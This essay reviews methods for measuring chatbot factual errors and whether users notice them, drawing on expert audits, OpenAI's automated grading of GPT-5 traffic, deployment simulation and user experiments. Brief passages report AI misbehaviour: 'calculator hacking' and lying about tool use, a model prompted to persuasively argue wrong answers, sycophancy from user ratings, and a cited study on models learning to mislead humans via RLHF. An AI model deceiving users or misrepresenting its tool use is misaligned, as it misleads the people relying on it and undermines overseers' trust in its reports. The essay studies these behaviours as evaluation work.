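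All eight errors came from Copilot and Gemini 3.5 Flash. ChatGPT 5.5 made no errors in its 11 answers, but 11 answers are too few to show that it rarely makes them. A chatbot that gets 20% of such questions wrong would have about a 9% chance of answering 11 in a row correctly.

### Tests with reference answers

Researchers can avoid some disagreements between experts by asking questions whose answers they settled in advance. In March 2026, Siebielec and Raciborski gave four chatbots 90 multiple-choice questions from a government website about vaccination (*Assessment of vaccine information accuracy across large language models*). Anyone with the answer key could have scored the test. Gemini got 98% right and ChatGPT 86%.

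Reference answers also let researchers measure what non-experts can work out for themselves. David Rein and colleagues did this in *GPQA* (2023), a set of 448 difficult multiple-choice questions written by specialists in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts in the relevant field got 65% right. Highly skilled people from other fields got only 34%, even though they could use the web freely and spent over half an hour per question on average.

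Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25% on average. If people know a share *k* of the answers and guess the rest, their expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. On that simple model, the non-experts' score of 34% means they knew about 12% of the answers, and the experts' score of 65% means they knew about 53%. Some of the experts' apparent mistakes may have been errors in the answer key.

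The study by Rein and colleagues is the best evidence that checking an answer can require knowledge users lack. Careful, educated non-experts with a search engine and plenty of time did only slightly better than chance on its questions. But the researchers designed the questions so that a web search would not settle them, and most questions people ask a chatbot are easier to look up. The non-experts also had to find the right answer themselves, whereas a chatbot's user can inspect its reasoning and may spot a flaw.

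Multiple-choice tests can make chatbots look more accurate than they are in conversation. A chatbot can choose the right option for a bad reason, and it cannot add false details to a one-letter answer. The health audit in BMJ's *Substantial amount of medical information provided by popular chatbots inaccurate and incomplete* (2026) suggests that this matters, since open-ended questions produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers. The other nine came from closed questions, which often had a single correct answer.

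### Would the user have noticed?

An expert who finds an error can also judge whether the user was likely to notice it. Markus Herklotz, Niklas Ippisch and Anna-Carolina Haensch did this in *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?*, which examined 2,389 pieces of feedback that GPT-4 gave 70 students on a practice statistics exam in Munich. The author who grades the real exam read every piece, and another author checked the ones the first had flagged. They disagreed about eight and changed five after discussing them. They counted 167 pieces with at least one error, or 7%.

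They then described two groups of errors. Students should easily notice those in the first group, such as an English word in German feedback. Errors in the second group were convincing but wrong explanations, which the authors feared would "silently" teach students incorrect ideas.

The authors did not count how many errors belonged to each group or test whether students noticed them. An auditor could do both by recording a judgement for every error and then asking some students to look for the same errors. The student test matters because a lecturer who knows the subject well may misjudge what a beginner would notice.

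In the same study, 11% of GPT-4's feedback contained an error when the student had answered incorrectly, compared with 2.6% when the student had answered correctly. A student who has just got a question wrong is probably in a poor position to recognise that the explanation is wrong too. In a survey at the end of the course, 93% of respondents rated the feedback as rather or very useful, so the lecturers would have learned little about the errors from the survey alone.

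### Are the questions realistic?

A chatbot's error rate on questions chosen by an auditor can differ from its error rate in real use. Suppose a chatbot gets 20% of medical questions wrong and 5% of all others. If half of the auditor's questions are medical but only a tenth of users' questions are, the auditor will find an error rate of 12.5%, while the rate in real use is 6.5%.

Audits of voting information show how much the error rate can depend on the task. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reported a study in which nearly a third of answers were incomplete or outdated. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) described a Washington Post test in which six chatbots were asked for voter guides for more than 3,000 addresses and failed to give the congressional district 48% of the time. Both figures are far higher than 13.9%, but the tasks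 were different, and the first study counted incomplete answers against the chatbots.

Auditors can respond by taking questions from real searches, as the EBU and BBC did, or from autocomplete suggestions. This makes the wording realistic, but people may ask chatbots different things than they type into search engines, and they often ask follow-up questions. Auditors can also measure the error rate for each subject and weight the results by how often people ask about it. In the example above, this would change the misleading 12.5% to the correct 6.5%.

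AI companies have the information needed for such weights, but outside auditors usually don't. In its response to the election story, for example, Anthropic told NPR that requests for advice on who or what to vote for appeared in about 0.01% of US conversations with Claude during a week in September 2026. A company could go further and have experts check a random sample of its real conversations, with users' identities removed. That would answer the objection completely if the experts covered the right fields and had enough information to judge each answer.

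Deliberately difficult questions are still useful for finding weaknesses. The health researchers learned how chatbots respond when a question invites misinformation, as some real questions do. But their 49.6% figure is not an estimate of how often chatbots give problematic health answers in general.

### Compared with whom?

Many audits compare chatbots with one another but not with people. If 20% of AI answers about the news contain a significant inaccuracy, a reader might ask how often a newspaper article or a friend's explanation contains one. The same question applies to Saturn's rule that an answer must include every required detail, since a human adviser replying to one message might also leave something out.

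An error count can be correct without a human baseline, because a false registration deadline is false whether or not an election official would have made the same mistake. The baseline matters when someone uses the count to decide whether people should rely on a chatbot, and the right comparison depends on what those people would otherwise do. Herklotz and colleagues chose not to compare GPT-4 with human tutors because students in the course of about 300 would otherwise have received no individual feedback.

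A baseline would also show how strict a rubric is. Auditors could mix professionals' answers with the chatbots' and have experts grade them all without knowing who wrote which. A failure rate of 57% on Saturn's test would be much less alarming if financial advisers failed it half the time than if they failed it 5% of the time.

### Keeping up with new models

Expert audits take so long that the models have often changed by the time the results appear. Tiller and colleagues questioned the chatbots in February 2025 and published in April 2026. One of the models, ChatGPT 3.5, dated from November 2022. The news audit was faster, but OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o as the default model in ChatGPT before the report came out in October 2025. None of these figures should be treated as measurements of the models people use at the end of 2026.

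The more recent voting and financial audits, which both tested 2026 models, show that errors remain common. To find out whether accuracy is improving, auditors need to repeat the same test. The BBC carried out a smaller audit in December 2024. Between that audit and the BBC's part of the 2025 audit, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% (of 362 answers) to 37% (of 237), a fall that is unlikely to be due to chance. The share with significant inaccuracies fell from 31% to 25%, which chance could more easily explain. The questions also changed, and the BBC switched from paid or business versions of some assistants to free ones, so even the larger fall is only a rough guide to progress.

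Metaxa and Engler (2026) argue in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* for continuous monitoring so that policymakers and the public can understand how AI affects politics. The EBU also said in its 2025 announcement it was looking for ways to continue its research on a rolling basis, but it does not appear to have published another international round in 2026.

Cost is a large part of the difficulty. Experts would need to grade about 2,550 answers from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 6% to 8% between Model A and Model B at the usual level of statistical significance. That is nearly as many as 271 journalists graded in the whole news audit, and experts would have to repeat the grading for every new model. The EBU and BBC concluded that future evaluations need to be quicker, more regular and larger.

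## The case for automated checking of real traffic

Outside auditors usually have to choose their own questions, and experts can grade only a few thousand answers. Supporters of automated checking propose to avoid both limits by taking a representative sample from a company's own conversation logs and having an AI model check every response in it.

A large sample is most useful for finding out where a model makes errors. Suppose 6% of answers contain an error. Experts who grade 2,550 answers can estimate that rate to within about 0.9 percentage points, while an automated grader that checks 100,000 can estimate it to within about 0.15. The experts' estimate may be good enough for the overall rate. But if a language is used in 1% of conversations, the experts would see only about 25 answers in it, while the automated grader would see about 1,000. However, a larger sample reduces only the uncertainty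 due to chance. A grader that misses half of all errors and raises no false alarms will estimate the rate at about 3%, however many answers it checks.

### How claim-by-claim grading works

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a check of this kind on ChatGPT, and describes the grading steps most fully for a companion test on public questions. Put together, the procedure is roughly this:

1. The company samples real conversations and removes details that could identify the user.
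2. The model being tested writes a response to each one.
3. An automated grader lists the factual claims in the response.
4. The grader searches the web for evidence on each claim. In the companion test, OpenAI's o3 model did this in batches of ten claims, with the original question and response in view.
5. The grader labels each claim true, false or unsure.
6. The company works out what share of claims are wrong and what share of responses contain an error.

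OpenAI took the practice of reporting errors by claim from two earlier benchmarks, FActScore and LongFact. Models write biographies of notable people for FActScore and detailed answers about particular objects or broad concepts for LongFact. These long answers are usually part right and part wrong, so a single grade for the whole answer would lose most of the information.

The claim-level error rate depends on how finely the grader divides the text. For example, in the sentence "A 2018 study held workshops in Manchester and Bristol and found that poetry boosts memory by 27%", only the finding is false. A grader that splits the sentence into two claims, the workshops and the finding, will mark half of them wrong. A grader that counts the date and each city as separate claims will mark a quarter of them wrong, though both graders will find that the response contains an error.

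### GPT-5's error rates

GPT-5 came in a fast version, gpt-5-main, and a slower version that reasons before answering, gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI compared them with the models they replaced, GPT-4o and o3, on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. All four could search the web. The card's chart, OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, gives these results:

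| Model | Claims that were wrong | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The claim-level rate here includes minor errors, while the response-level rate counts only responses with at least one major error.

For gpt-5-thinking, the share of claims that were wrong is almost equal to the share of responses with a major error. This is surprising because a response with several claims has several chances to be wrong. The chart implies that the model made about 7.5 claims per response, of which 0.34 were wrong on average. If those errors fell at random, about 29% of responses would contain at least one, but only 4.8% contained a major error. If all the errors had been major, those responses would have averaged about seven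 each, so most of the errors were probably minor.

The last column shows correct claims per response, which helps identify misleading improvements in the error rates. A model can lower its claim-level error rate by padding its answers with obvious truths, and its response-level rate by saying less. The newer models made slightly fewer correct claims per response than the ones they replaced, but the drop for gpt-5-thinking (from 7.7 to 7.2) is far too small to explain the 78% fall in responses with a major error.

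The results also suggest that the choice of questions affects the measured error rate. On questions from two public benchmarks, FActScore and LongFact, only 0.7% to 1.0% of gpt-5-thinking's claims were wrong, according to OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. On prompts like those of real users, the figure was 4.5%. The grading may have differed between the two tests, but anyone who relied on the public benchmarks could have underestimated the error rate in ordinary use by a factor of four or more.

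### How well the grader agreed with people

To validate the grader, OpenAI had people independently judge claims the grader had extracted, and they agreed with it on 75% of them. OpenAI then inspected the disagreements by hand and found that the grader tended to correctly identify more factual errors than the people did. OpenAI took this as grounds for trusting the grader.

That reading is plausible. The grader can search for every claim without getting tired, and a person who doesn't know the subject may miss an error even with web access, as the GPQA study found. But inspecting disagreements cannot reveal errors that both sides missed, and the people never saw claims the grader failed to extract. OpenAI's description also leaves out how many claims the check covered and whether the inspectors knew which verdict was the grader's.

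The 75% agreement rate probably does not apply to gpt-5-thinking's ordinary claims either. The grader and the people disagreed on 25% of claims. Leaving aside any "unsure" verdicts, exactly one side marked each of those claims wrong, so the shares the two sides marked wrong must add up to at least 25%. If the grader marked more claims wrong than the people did, as OpenAI's account suggests, it must have marked at least 12.5% wrong. That is nearly three times the 4.5% it found for gpt-5-thinking, so the claims in the check probably came from weaker models or from a set chosen to contain many errors.

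Correcting a rate for a grader's mistakes is a separate statistical problem. An uncorrected rate can still be useful for comparing two models, as long as the same grader checks both and makes similar mistakes on each.

### Why the cards cannot be compared

OpenAI ran a similar test for GPT-5.2 in December 2025. *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes GPT-5.2 Thinking as on par with its predecessors or slightly better. The card gives the rates in charts. The table lists the values reported in Lyubimova's news item about the card, beside the original figures for GPT-5.

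| Model | Card | Claims that were wrong | Responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | GPT-5, August 2025 | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 0.8% | 5.8% |

Between the two cards, GPT-5 Thinking's claim-level error rate fell by three-quarters, while its response-level rate rose by half. OpenAI warns that figures for older models may vary slightly because it tests their latest versions, but these changes are large and go in opposite directions, so the method must have changed. For example, a grader that split responses into more claims and was stricter about what counted as a major error could produce this pattern without any change in the model.

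Comparing GPT-5's original figures with GPT-5.2's would therefore be a mistake. The figures within the December card show that wrong claims fell by 27% and that responses with a major error became about a fifth less common. Using GPT-5's original figures instead would suggest that wrong claims fell by 82% and that responses with a major error became about a fifth more common.

OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025), gives figures close to Lyubimova's. It reports that 93.9% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's answers were free of errors when it could search the web, compared with 91.2% for GPT-5.1 Thinking. The error rates were therefore 8.8% for GPT-5.1, the same as Lyubimova's figure, and 6.1% for GPT-5.2, slightly above the 5.8% she reports.

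The post describes the improvement as 30% fewer responses with errors, which sounds much better than the card's "on par". In absolute terms, the share of answers with errors fell by 2.7 percentage points. Without web search, it fell by only 0.7 points, from 12.7% to 12.0%. The post also says that the models that detected the errors may make mistakes.

In *GPT‑5.2*, stephenvantran (2025) cites a Mashable report that GPT-5.2 Thinking hallucinated 10.9% of the time, compared with 12.7% for GPT-5.1 and 16.8% for GPT-5. The GPT-5.1 figure matches the launch post's rate without web search, so all three appear to be response-level rates without web search. Writers could therefore report GPT-5.2's error rate as 0.8%, 5.8% or 10.9%, depending on whether they count claims or responses and whether the model has web access.

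The GPT-5.2 card also used an AI model to sort prompts by subject. With web access, GPT-5.2 Thinking had an error rate below 1% in each of five fields, including finance and tax, law, and news. The broadcasters' audit found significant inaccuracies in 20% of answers about the news, but the two results don't necessarily conflict. If OpenAI's rate is per claim, a model that made ten claims per response and got 0.9% of them wrong could have errors in up to 9% of its responses. The audit also used older models and different questions.

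### The move to flagged conversations

OpenAI stopped giving these rates in its later system cards. The safety evaluations in the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) have no section on factual errors. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) has one, but it covers only conversations that users had flagged. This was the first card in this line to report such a test, although OpenAI had already quoted results from flagged conversations when it launched GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4. The GPT-5.6 card in July also gave factual error rates only for flagged conversations.

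GPT-5.2's card is the last of these models' cards to estimate how often ChatGPT makes factual errors in representative use. OpenAI reported that on flagged conversations, GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often because it made more claims per response.

OpenAI still used representative samples in the GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 cards to estimate how often the models would deceive users or produce disallowed content, such as harassment.

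### Deployment Simulation

A company that grades only live traffic learns about a new model's errors after people have started relying on it. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026) describes a way to estimate problems earlier. OpenAI takes recent conversations with its current model, cuts each one off after a user message, and has the unreleased model write the next reply. Graders then check those replies for problems. After the release, OpenAI runs the same graders on live conversations to see whether the forecasts were right.

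*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content that OpenAI forbids and lying about tool use, but not general factual accuracy.

One of their comparisons is still relevant to the choice between representative and flagged conversations. OpenAI also keeps sets of difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Like user-flagged sets, these are selected on the basis of past failures. The researchers looked at 13 cases in which the frequency of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 cases, and the difficult prompts did so in 7, about what chance would produce. The sample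 is small, and factual errors may behave differently, but the result suggests that tests built from past failures can be poor at predicting changes in real use.

The forecasts of exact rates were less impressive. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so a problem that occurred 10 times in 100,000 replies might have been forecast to occur 15 times or about 7. For GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same did about as well overall, because many rates barely changed. The simulation beat that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where rates changed substantially.

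Williams and colleagues' worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the live product.

Factual errors would be easier to forecast in one respect. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and factual errors are thousands of times more common than that. But a forecast that was off by a factor of 1.5 would be too inaccurate for many purposes. In the earlier example, Model B's error rate was only 1.33 times Model A's, so a forecast that far off could show an improvement from Model A to Model B when the answers had got worse.

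A developer can reduce this problem by simulating both models and comparing the results, since flaws in the simulation should affect both similarly. OpenAI did this for GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5. The category closest to factual error in that comparison was "fabricated facts", and OpenAI warned that its judge for this category has lower precision, meaning more of its flags are false alarms. OpenAI treats fabrication as a form of deception, so the category probably excludes many honest mistakes.

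### Privacy and access to the logs

People tell chatbots about their health, money and relationships, and many would not want a company to reuse those conversations, even with their names removed. For Deployment Simulation, OpenAI used only conversations from people who allow it to use their data to improve its models. It automatically removed identifying details and published only totals.

These protections make the sample less representative. The researchers left out temporary chats, business accounts and traffic from developers' own applications. For technical reasons, they also left out conversations with attached files, such as a request to summarise an attached research paper.

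Removing personal details can also cause grading errors. When GPT-5.5 seemed to fabricate facts more often than GPT-5.4, OpenAI suspected that its de-identification process was causing false alarms. For instance, if the process deleted the name of a user's employer from the conversation, a response that mentioned the employer might look fabricated.

Access is a harder problem for outsiders. Companies hold the logs and decide which rates to publish, so nobody else can supply the representative rates missing from OpenAI's later cards. Williams and colleagues tested a partial substitute, a public collection of conversations called WildChat. Its creators gave people free access to ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024 in return for permission to publish their chats.

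The researchers ran their simulation on 100,000 of these conversations. Forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. The forecasts were right about which of two models was better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Outside auditors could use WildChat to look for large differences between companies' models, but it is too old and too imprecise to give a reliable rate for current use.

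### The test of Google's AI Overviews

Outsiders can also run automated checks on their own questions. The New York Times commissioned the AI start-up Oumi to test AI Overviews and published the results in April 2026. The Decoder reports that Oumi examined 4,326 Google searches in two rounds. The overviews were correct 85% of the time in October 2025, when Google's Gemini 2 model wrote them, and 91% of the time in February 2026, after Google switched to Gemini 3.

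Oumi tested the real product with questions from a benchmark rather than from real traffic. The benchmark, SimpleQA, has more than 4,000 difficult factual questions with reference answers, and OpenAI built it to test AI models. Oumi's software typed each question into Google, captured the overview and collected the passages it cited. One AI model then compared the overview with the reference answer, and another, Oumi's own HallOumi++, checked whether the cited passages supported each claim. Oumi identifies the first model as GPT-5 in one place and GPT-4 in another. People checked a small sample of the verdicts.

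The 91% covers only the answer to the question. Oumi checked whether the sources supported the other facts in the overview, but not whether those facts were true. Only 39% of overviews were both correct and fully supported. Among correct overviews, the share with at least one unsupported claim rose from 37% in the first round to 56% in the second. An unsupported claim can still be true, but users can't confirm it by following the links. Although accuracy improved between the rounds, the remaining errors probably became harder for users to catch.

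Google said the study had "serious holes". It objected that SimpleQA's questions don't resemble what people search for and that some of its reference answers are wrong. It said it preferred a version that has about a quarter as many questions, with checked answers. Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on the two versions are within about 3% of each other. This is a fair response to the complaint about wrong reference answers, but it doesn't show that the questions resemble real searches. Google's preferred version has the same problem, since its questions come from the same benchmark.

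The choice of questions matters most when journalists apply the error rate to all of Google's searches. Search Engine Land started from more than 5 trillion searches a year and concluded that tens of millions of answers an hour may be wrong. The calculation gives about 51 million if every search shows an overview (5 trillion × 9% ÷ 8,760 hours). *Google’s AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day* (Chandler, 2026) gives up to 225 billion a year, or about 26 million an hour, which matches the same calculation if only half of searches show an overview.

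Both totals assume that overviews are wrong as often on ordinary searches as on SimpleQA. Many searches are much easier than SimpleQA's questions, which were designed to be challenging, so the true total could be far lower. If overviews appeared on half of all searches and 2% of those overviews were wrong, there would be 50 billion wrong answers a year. But some real searches are harder to answer than a short factual question, and an overview can be right on the main point and wrong about something else. The test shows that AI Overviews still make errors on factual questions. The number of wrong answers Google gives each day remains unknown, but Google could estimate it from its logs.

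### Claims the web cannot settle

Even with complete logs, a grader can only check claims it can find evidence for. A response may depend on a user's employment contract or on what a doctor said at an appointment, and no web search will show whether the model described either correctly. Other claims concern unpublished work or events too recent for reliable coverage.

A company's measured error rate can change considerably depending on how it counts claims the grader is unsure about. Suppose a grader labels 900 of 1,000 claims true, 40 false and 60 unsure. The error rate is 4% if the company counts the unsure claims as correct, and 10% if it counts them as wrong. Leaving them out gives 4.3%, but that is a fair estimate only if they are wrong about as often as the rest. Claims that are hard to look up may well be wrong more often, because the model also had less information about them. If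 the company publishes the unsure share with its error rate, readers can at least see the possible range.

A grader can also find evidence and still reach the wrong verdict. For example, Copilot's claim about a bird flu vaccine trial would have passed if the grader had opened the 2006 article it relied on without checking the date. If the tested model and the grader search the same web, an outdated or mistaken page can mislead both.

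A grader that checks only what a response says also misses what it leaves out, and omissions caused more than half of the failures in Saturn's financial audit. To catch them, a grader would need a list of what a good answer should contain, written or approved by someone who knows the subject.

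## The case for planting errors to see who notices

Experts and automated graders can estimate how many answers are wrong, but not how many of the errors users notice. Supporters of planting errors want researchers to measure this by showing people a mix of correct answers and answers with deliberate errors, then recording which ones people accept, check and correct.

People in these experiments often miss the errors. Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave secretly varied whether an AI assistant was right. Their 1,372 participants accepted its faulty reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7%, according to Orland's *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*.

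### Doubting, checking and acting

A user can suspect that an answer is wrong and still follow it. TechRepublic's *AI Chatbot Warnings May Not Stop Hallucinations, Researchers Say* (2026) describes a June 2026 review of research on chatbots that give advice on behalf of organisations such as hospitals and banks. The reviewers distinguish between doubting an answer, checking it, checking it successfully, and changing what one does. For example, a patient might doubt a chatbot's advice about a drug and look it up, but find a page that repeats the mistake and take the drug anyway.

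Most studies in the review measured whether people relied on the AI, but few directly measured whether they doubted or checked its answers. An experiment that records only the final decision can't show whether someone who followed a wrong answer had never suspected it or had checked it badly.

People can reject a wrong answer without noticing the error in it. If they reject 30% of wrong answers and 30% of right ones, they aren't telling the two apart. Researchers therefore need to include correct answers and compare how people respond to each kind.

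Some measures also depend on the proportion of answers that are wrong. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) defines "false trust" as the share of wrong answers among those people judge correct. Suppose people accept 70% of wrong answers and 90% of right ones. If half the answers in an experiment are wrong, false trust is 44%. If 6% are wrong, as with Model A, it is under 5%, even though people are no better at noticing errors. The share of wrong answers that people accept doesn't have this problem, as long as people are equally careful in both settings.

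### What people do when they can check

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) tested whether people catch errors when they can look things up. They gave 199 participants six multiple-choice questions, such as which non-primate animals first showed that they could recognise themselves in a mirror. A chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 suggested an answer to each question, with links to sources. Three of its six suggestions were wrong, and the researchers varied which three.

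Participants could question the chatbot further, press a button that searched Google, or use any other source. A browser extension recorded the pages they opened, so the study did not rely on their memories of what they had checked. About half the participants had a chatbot with a neutral style, and the rest had a warm one that used emojis and began its answers with "Amazing question!"

About 72% of participants checked at least one outside page during the task, and about 62% did so on any given question. Checking depended much more on the person than on the question. Eighty-two participants visited an ordinary website for all six questions, and 63 never did. Participants were no more likely to check a wrong answer than a right one, so they were not checking because they sensed that a particular answer was wrong.

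Yazan and colleagues found that people who trusted chatbots more were less likely to consult outside sources. However, the researchers measured trust after the task, so low trust may have resulted from catching the chatbot in a mistake, rather than causing people to check.

Under the researchers' statistical model, an average participant had about a 35% chance of agreeing with a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot and about a 53% chance of agreeing with one from the warm chatbot. Someone choosing at random among the four options would agree 25% of the time. Only seven participants mentioned the chatbot's warmth when explaining how they decided whether to trust it.

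Whether the chatbot was correct was by far the best predictor of whether participants were. A correct suggestion multiplied their odds of being right by nearly eight. When the suggestion was wrong, participants did better if they trusted chatbots less, thought the question was hard for a chatbot, or knew more AI terms, such as "hallucination" and "token". People who felt familiar with the topic did worse.

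Yazan and colleagues emphasise that consulting other AI sources predicted higher accuracy and ordinary web searches did not. This is weak evidence that a second chatbot helps people catch errors, because the benefit was clear only when the first chatbot was right. When it was wrong, neither the number of AI sources nor the number of ordinary websites people visited significantly predicted accuracy.

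The choice of questions may explain part of this. The researchers picked questions on which sources conflict and took the wrong answers from common mistakes in search results, so a quick search could easily confirm the error. One question was when a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right. The official answer was 2009, when France did so. The planted error was 2000, when Estonia gave internet access a legal basis, and the researchers acknowledge that 2000 would be correct if the question were worded slightly differently. A participant who checked carefully and chose Estonia's date would count as having missed an error.

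A September 2026 study by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar gave people an easier way to check. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes the experiment. The researchers told 477 people that they were helping to test an AI health assistant. Each person sent it one question and received false information, such as a claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. Some received it in a highly conversational style and others in a plainer one. The researchers also varied what came with the answer:

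- a small icon warning that the information might be wrong
- a button that people had to press to check the answer before they could continue
- a button that people could press if they wanted to check
- no means of checking

Nearly half of those who had the option to check the chatbot's answer did so. People found the false information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational. Trust fell only among those who pressed a button to check, and the warning icon alone did not lower it. People who chose to check may have been more sceptical to begin with, and McVerry does not give separate results for those who were required to check. The button showed people whether evidence supported the answer, which is much more helpful than a page of conflicting search results.

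### When people stop saying "I don't know"

A wrong answer can also stop people from using what they already know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants got six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them.

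Some participants also had access to an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, which got these questions wrong almost every time. It answered live in the first study. In the later studies, the researchers used recordings of its wrong answers, and in the fourth they displayed an answer automatically, much as a search engine displays an AI summary. In Studies 2 to 4, some participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining to answer.

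| Study | Participants | How people got the AI's answer | Declined to answer, without AI | Declined to answer, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 314 | On request | 36% | 6% |
| 1b | 310 | On request | 44% | 3% |
| 2 | 812 | On request | 17% (21% with money at stake) | 1% (2%) |
| 3 | 843 | On request | 32% (41%) | 2% (8%) |
| 4 | 853 | Automatically | 35% (39%) | 1% (7%) |

With no money at stake, people without AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, while people with AI answered 9.2% correctly. Some people with AI must have given its wrong answer when they knew the right one or could have guessed it. A user who knows enough to catch an error may therefore still miss it. In Study 2, which asked people how confident they were in their answers, those with AI averaged 76 out of 100, compared with 30 for those without it.

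This matters for complaints because a person who is confident in a wrong answer has little reason to recheck it, while someone who says "I don't know" is still looking for an answer and might discover the error later.

The AI was almost always wrong in these experiments, and Marcoccia and colleagues did not test what happens when it is usually right. They also did not record whether people looked up the answers elsewhere. Their results show that having an AI answer available can make people less willing to admit they don't know something, but not how often people notice errors in ordinary chatbot use.

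### Learning which assistant to trust

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that users became more careful with an AI that kept making mistakes only when someone told them about the mistakes.

Psychology students answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts. They then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, which the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as it could. In the groups compared here, GPT-4.5 argued for either the correct answer in all of the first four conversations or the wrong answer in all of them. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student.

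The first two experiments used a fifth question that the participant was unsure about. The third used the question the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the assistant always argued for a wrong answer. The table shows how often the assistant changed the participant's mind.

| Fifth question | Did participants learn the correct answer after each conversation? | Assistant right in the first four | Assistant wrong in the first four |
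|---|---|---|---|
| Participant unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Participant unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Participant confident and correct | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Participant confident and correct | No | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row was about as persuasive as one that had been right four times (the difference between 38% and 48% could be due to chance). When participants were unsure, the assistant was no more persuasive arguing for the truth than for a falsehood. So the 11% who resisted the unreliable assistant may not have been noticing errors.

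People who started out confident could sometimes tell whether the assistant was right. In the first conversations of the first two experiments, before the assistant had a track record, it changed people's minds 84% of the time when it was right and 57% of the time when it was wrong.

The third experiment also suggests that a good record can make an error harder to notice. After seeing the assistant proved right four times, 67% of participants gave up a correct answer they had been confident about, compared with 38% when the assistant had been right four times but nobody had confirmed it. This fits Illingworth's worry that people check less as AI improves, which Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) also raises.

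In the second experiment, participants who received no feedback thought the unreliable assistant was wrong more often than the reliable one (4.0 compared with 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but they followed both equally often. In an older and much smaller study, *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), 15 of the 16 people who followed a flattering model's answers throughout a task said that its responses were not reliable or accurate. If users behave this way outside experiments, their continued use of a chatbot does not show that they believe what it says.

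These acceptance rates are probably higher than for an ordinary wrong answer, because the researchers told the model to persuade participants and allowed it to invent false information. But when the third experiment replaced the conversation with a single line stating the wrong answer, 16% to 19% of participants without feedback still gave up an answer they had been confident about.

### Small errors and large ones

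Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, measured how much harder minor errors are to notice than major ones, using 419 people and 54 general questions. For each question, they had ChatGPT write a correct answer, one with a minor error and one with a major error. One question was what colour the sun looks from space. The correct answer was white, the minor error was pale violet, and the major error was neon green, described as a closely guarded secret of space agencies.

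Each participant saw six answers of each kind. They could like, dislike or share each answer, and then they rated its accuracy. About half the participants saw a warning with every answer that it might contain inaccurate information.

| Type of answer | Errors recognised, no warning | Errors recognised, with warning | Answers disliked (both groups) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major error | 48.4% | 57.4% | 47.9% |
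| Minor error | 25.3% | 31.8% | 27.8% |
| Correct | – | – | 10.4% |

The warning helped people recognise errors without making them rate correct answers as less accurate. But even with a warning on every answer, they missed about two-thirds of the minor errors. The June 2026 review found that such warnings had weak and mixed effects, so the benefit may not carry over to other settings.

The dislikes also suggest that mistaken complaints could make up an even larger share of complaints than in the earlier example. Suppose users of Model A, which gets 6% of its answers wrong, disliked correct answers as often as these participants did, and wrong answers as often as participants disliked minor errors. Out of 100,000 answers, they would dislike 1,668 wrong ones and 9,776 correct ones, so 85% of the dislikes would be mistaken.

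### Does training on human approval hide errors?

User ratings probably made GPT-4o more sycophantic, and training on human approval might also make a model's errors more convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this possibility in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for this kind of training.

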